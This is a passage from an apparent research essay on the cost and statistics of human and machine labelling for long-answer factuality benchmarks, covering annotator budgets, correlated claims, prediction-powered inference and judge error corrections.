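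At 240 words a minute, an annotator would need six minutes to read an average document in TRIVIA+, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and over an hour to read the longest, before checking anything. Machine labels are least reliable on the long documents, which take people longest to label. The F1 of a Claude judge fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000.

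Some claims can't be checked from the source alone. The annotators for *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) could consult medical references such as PubMed, and they took a long time on complicated case reports. Cecil and Freedman let their first labellers skip a question if they found no good source after about ten minutes of searching.

Paying for expertise doesn't guarantee that labellers will find the errors. Cecil and Freedman had a mixed group label the answers first, then paid other doctors to review the sections where someone, or GPT-5, suspected an error. Of the errors that the reviewing doctors confirmed, AI researchers in the first group had found 37%, students 22% and medical professionals 12%. Each type of labeller had worked on a different selection of sections, so the comparison is rough. The researchers and students had to look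 up at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory, so the instructions may have mattered more than the qualifications.

The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Two doctors gave the same verdict on 81% of the sections they both reviewed, and two fact-checkers on 67%. A doctor and a fact-checker agreed 73% of the time. Most of these sections were already in dispute, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. An hour of a doctor's time costs more than four times as much as an hour of a fact-checker's, but these agreement rates don't show whose verdicts were right.

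### A budget for one new genre

Suppose a researcher wants to test one model on a new genre, such as explanations of legal rights, with 200 answers of 35 claims each, or 7,000 claims. One person labelling 350 claims an hour would finish in 20 hours. If two people each labelled every claim, it would take 40 hours of work in total, which costs $1,000 at $25 an hour.

The cost rises quickly if the work is slower or needs specialists. The table compares this budget with two others. One uses the $30 rate for fact-checkers and the slower end of the range of times implied by FActScore's prices. The other uses the $130 rate for doctors and the 18 minutes that medical experts spent on each doctor-written summary.

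| Labellers | Time per answer | Hours for two labels each | Hourly pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General labellers with the evidence supplied | 6 minutes | 40 | $25 | $1,000 |
| Fact-checkers | 16 minutes | 107 | $30 | $3,200 |
| Doctors reading hospital notes | 18 minutes | 120 | $130 | $15,600 |

These totals leave out designing the test, training annotators and settling their disagreements. Min and colleagues gave every worker a two-hour qualification test. Giving a test like that to ten candidates at $25 an hour would add $500. Their annotators disagreed on 4% to 12% of claims, depending on the system. If two people disagreed on 10% of the 7,000 claims, paying a third person to settle 100 claims an hour would add $175. That brings the cheapest budget to about $1,700, before platform fees and the researchers' own time, which could easily be the largest cost.

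### Why 7,000 claims count as about 900

Claims from the same answer are not independent pieces of evidence. If a model confuses the subject with somebody else, many of its claims will be wrong together, and if the subject is famous, most will probably be right. Survey statisticians handle this with a standard formula:

effective number of claims = total claims / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of claims per answer, and r is the correlation between claims in the same answer, where 0 means the claims are independent and 1 means they are all true or all false together. With 35 claims per answer and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 34 × 0.2, or 7.8. The 7,000 claims therefore give about as much information as 900 independent ones.

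If 70% of the claims are true, the margin of error is about 3 points. A researcher who treated all 7,000 claims as independent would report 1.1 points and might mistake noise for a real difference between models. The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, and it is worth measuring in a small pilot because a correlation of 0.05 would give about 2,600 effective claims, while 0.4 would give about 480.

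Labelling more claims from the same answers soon adds little information. If the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2, 200 answers can't be worth more than 1,000 independent claims, however long the answers are. Labelling ten random claims from each answer would be worth 714 independent claims. That is 80% of the information from labelling every claim, for 29% of the labels. The saving in time would be smaller, because labellers would still have to read each answer and its source.

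The same problem arises when several answers share a source. Using 100 summaries of only 20 patients saved each medical expert ten hours, but errors about the same patient are probably correlated.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The machine labels everything, and people label a random sample. The difference between human and machine labels on that sample then corrects the machine's average:

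estimate = average machine label on the large set + average of (human label − machine label) on the small set

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 independent claims and accepts 74% of them. People label another 500, of which they accept 69% and the judge accepts 73%. The judge is too generous by 4 points on the small set, so the corrected estimate is 74% − 4%, or 70%. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the machine labels / N)

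where n is the number of human-labelled claims and N is the number labelled only by the machine. If the judge and the people disagreed on 50 of the 500 claims, the margin is 2.9 points. Using only the 500 human labels would give a margin of 4.1 points, and reaching 2.9 that way would take almost 1,000 labels.

The formula assumes independent items, so for long answers it is safer to average the labels within each answer and count each answer as one item. The human-labelled items must also be a random sample. If people label only the cases that were difficult for the judge, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

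The saving depends on how accurate the judge is. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can do worse than human labels alone if the machine labels are inaccurate. Its tuned version multiplies the machine labels in both parts of the formula by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone.

The table shows how many human labels each version saves if 70% of claims are true, the judge also accepts 70%, and machine labels are almost unlimited.

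| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels saved, original version | Human labels saved, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 78% |
| 90% | 52% | 58% |
| 84% | 24% | 38% |
| 79% | None | 25% |
| 70% | None (43% more needed) | 8% |

In the original version, a judge with 90% agreement roughly halves the number of human labels needed, but one with 84% agreement reduces it by only a quarter. On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge was right about 75% of the time and flagged too many answers. Its precision and recall imply that the original version would need about 4% more human labels than using no judge, while the tuned version would need about a quarter fewer.

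A judge's agreement with people can be a misleading guide to how many human labels it saves. If 95% of claims are true, a judge that accepts every claim agrees with people 95% of the time but saves no labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that with unlimited machine labels, the largest share of human labels a judge can save is the square of the correlation between its labels and the true ones.

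They also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. But a judge that can read the relevant document may be more accurate than a model answering from memory, and then the limit doesn't apply.

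Without a correction, even a fairly accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly, to grade ten leading models, and their order changed considerably. When a better model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer as incorrect.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses another correction, based on how often the judge accepts true claims (its sensitivity) and rejects false ones (its specificity):

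true share = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and accepts 69% overall, the true share is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. This calculation works even if the test set has a different share of true claims from the set used to check the judge, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, which is risky when the genre changes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge is more accurate on some parts of a test than on others.

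Each new genre needs its own human labels, because the judge's error rates can differ between genres. Suppose a researcher measures those rates on biographies and applies them to explanations, where the judge accepts only 70% of true claims. If 70% of the claims in the explanations are true, the judge accepts 55%, and the formula corrects this to 50%. The corrected score is 20 points too low, while the uncorrected score was 15 points too low.

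Researchers also need enough labels to measure the judge's accuracy. With simple random sampling, measuring a 90% agreement rate to within 3 points takes about 380 independent labels. Expert labels for clinical text are expensive, so Unell, Dullerud and colleagues ask in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* how few human labels are enough.

### Several judges at different prices

Cowen-Breen and colleagues extended the tuned version in 2026 to cover several judges with different prices. Their method, MultiPPI, uses a small fully labelled sample to estimate how the judges' labels correlate with the target and with each other, then calculates how many labels to buy from each judge or combination of judges.

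In the test of MultiPPI on biographies of computer scientists, 250 items were assumed to have labels already. The cheap judges were groups of one to three copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which debated each item for one or two rounds. MultiPPI had a lower error than every alternative at every budget. With the largest budgets, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time, but this small gap disappeared with 1,000 labelled items.

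This test used Gemini's own verdicts as the right answers, so it doesn't show how well the method reproduces human judgments. Another experiment, which compared two chatbots, did use human votes. The more expensive of two Gemini judges gave verdicts that correlated no better with those votes than the cheaper one's did.

### What machine labels can't replace

These corrections are only as accurate as the human labels they use. Suppose 20% of the sections in a set of answers contain errors, but the labellers find only a quarter of those. The corrected estimate will be about 5%, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Cecil and Freedman's first labellers missed an even larger share, so a researcher may learn more by carefully checking 100 answers a second time than by quickly checking 200.

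Language models can help with that second look. In the same study, GPT-5 flagged 389 sections that no first labeller had marked as wrong. In total, doctors reviewed 834 sections and judged that 703 contained errors. GPT-5 had flagged 530 of these and missed the other 173, so it was useful for finding errors but not good enough to replace the labellers. The doctors mostly did not see errors that neither people nor GPT-5 had suspected.

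The corrections also fix only the average, but a researcher testing a detector needs to know which individual claims are false. Machine labels are especially risky for this because the judge may make the same mistakes as the detector, as probably happened on TRIVIA+. A judge can also be wrong about the same myth as the model it grades.

Using two judges doesn't solve this if they learned from similar data. Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every claim in it. On those answers, the machine labels agreed with two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (kappas of 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.92).

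But this filter removed 39% of the claims, and it could not catch mistakes that both models made. The discarded answers averaged about 8.5 claims and the kept ones 4.3, so the filter removed many of the longer answers. A similar filter on a test of explanations could remove much of what makes explanations different from short answers.

### More genres or more answers?

With a fixed budget, a researcher has to choose between labelling more answers in one genre and covering more genres. The earlier analysis of VeriScore found that models of similar quality have different strengths in different genres. For the eight middle models, the variance from this was about 7, after removing sampling error. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 400), the error in comparing a model's general quality with that of similar models is roughly

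error variance = (7 + 400 / answers per genre) / number of genres

Suppose each genre costs $1,000 to set up and each answer costs $5 to label, as in the cheapest budget above. The table shows what $6,000 buys for one model.

| Plan | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 genre, 1,000 answers | 7.4 | 2.7 points |
| 2 genres, 400 answers each | 4.0 | 2.0 points |
| 3 genres, 200 answers each | 3.0 | 1.7 points |
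| 4 genres, 100 answers each | 2.8 | 1.7 points |
| 5 genres, 40 answers each | 3.4 | 1.8 points |

Putting everything into one genre is clearly the worst choice, while the plans with three to five genres differ little. The best number of answers per genre is

√((400 / 7) × (set-up cost / cost per answer))

which is about 107 here. If doctors label the answers at $78 each, it falls to about 27, so expensive labels are a reason to spread them over more genres. The variance of 7 comes from only eight models and six genres, so these numbers are a rough guide. They also apply only to a test of general quality. A hospital choosing a model to summarize patient records should spend its whole budget on patient records.

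### Keeping the test usable

A test of long answers also has running costs, because each new model makes new claims that people have to label. For short questions, a researcher can write one answer key and use it to grade every new model. In the cheapest budget above, each additional model costs $1,000. A judge that halves the number of human labels would reduce that to about $500, but only if people check a fresh sample of the new model's answers.

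The original labellers may no longer be available when newer models need testing. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts graded models on business decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes infeasible as researchers lose access to those experts. New experts would give somewhat different scores, so the researchers would have to compare the two groups statistically or repeat the whole study. Having the new experts relabel some of the old answers would at least show how much stricter or more lenient they are than the original group.

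Test questions can also end up in models' training data, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, notes that fixed test sets are prone to this. A model may then score well because it was trained on the questions and answers, and the test will overstate how truthful it is on new ones. Keeping some questions private helps, as does writing new ones regularly, but new questions cost money and make scores from different years harder to compare. Using recent material works only for a while. Song and colleagues' book test used titles from 2023 and 2024, which may be in the training data of models trained since then.

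Labels also go out of date as facts change. Min and colleagues' automatic scorer used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023. A fixed copy keeps scores comparable, but a newer model can lose marks for correctly reporting something that happened later. FreshQA, a set of short questions about changing facts, avoids this because its maintainers publish updated versions. Dating each label, as Niwa and colleagues did, would let a researcher recheck only the claims likely to have changed.

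When a company retires a model, nobody can collect new answers from it, so later researchers can only use what the dataset's creators saved. Dentan and colleagues stored every answer along with the model's scores for 24 candidate words or word fragments at each step, so others can test new uncertainty methods without running the models again. Dentan and colleagues did not save the attention weights, which record how strongly the model links each word to earlier ones, so researchers can't use the stored data to test detectors that rely on those weights.

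Judges may also need replacing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether judges trained on older models' answers can still grade those of newer models. Newer models may make subtler mistakes, so a judge's past agreement with people is weak evidence that it will grade the next model correctly.
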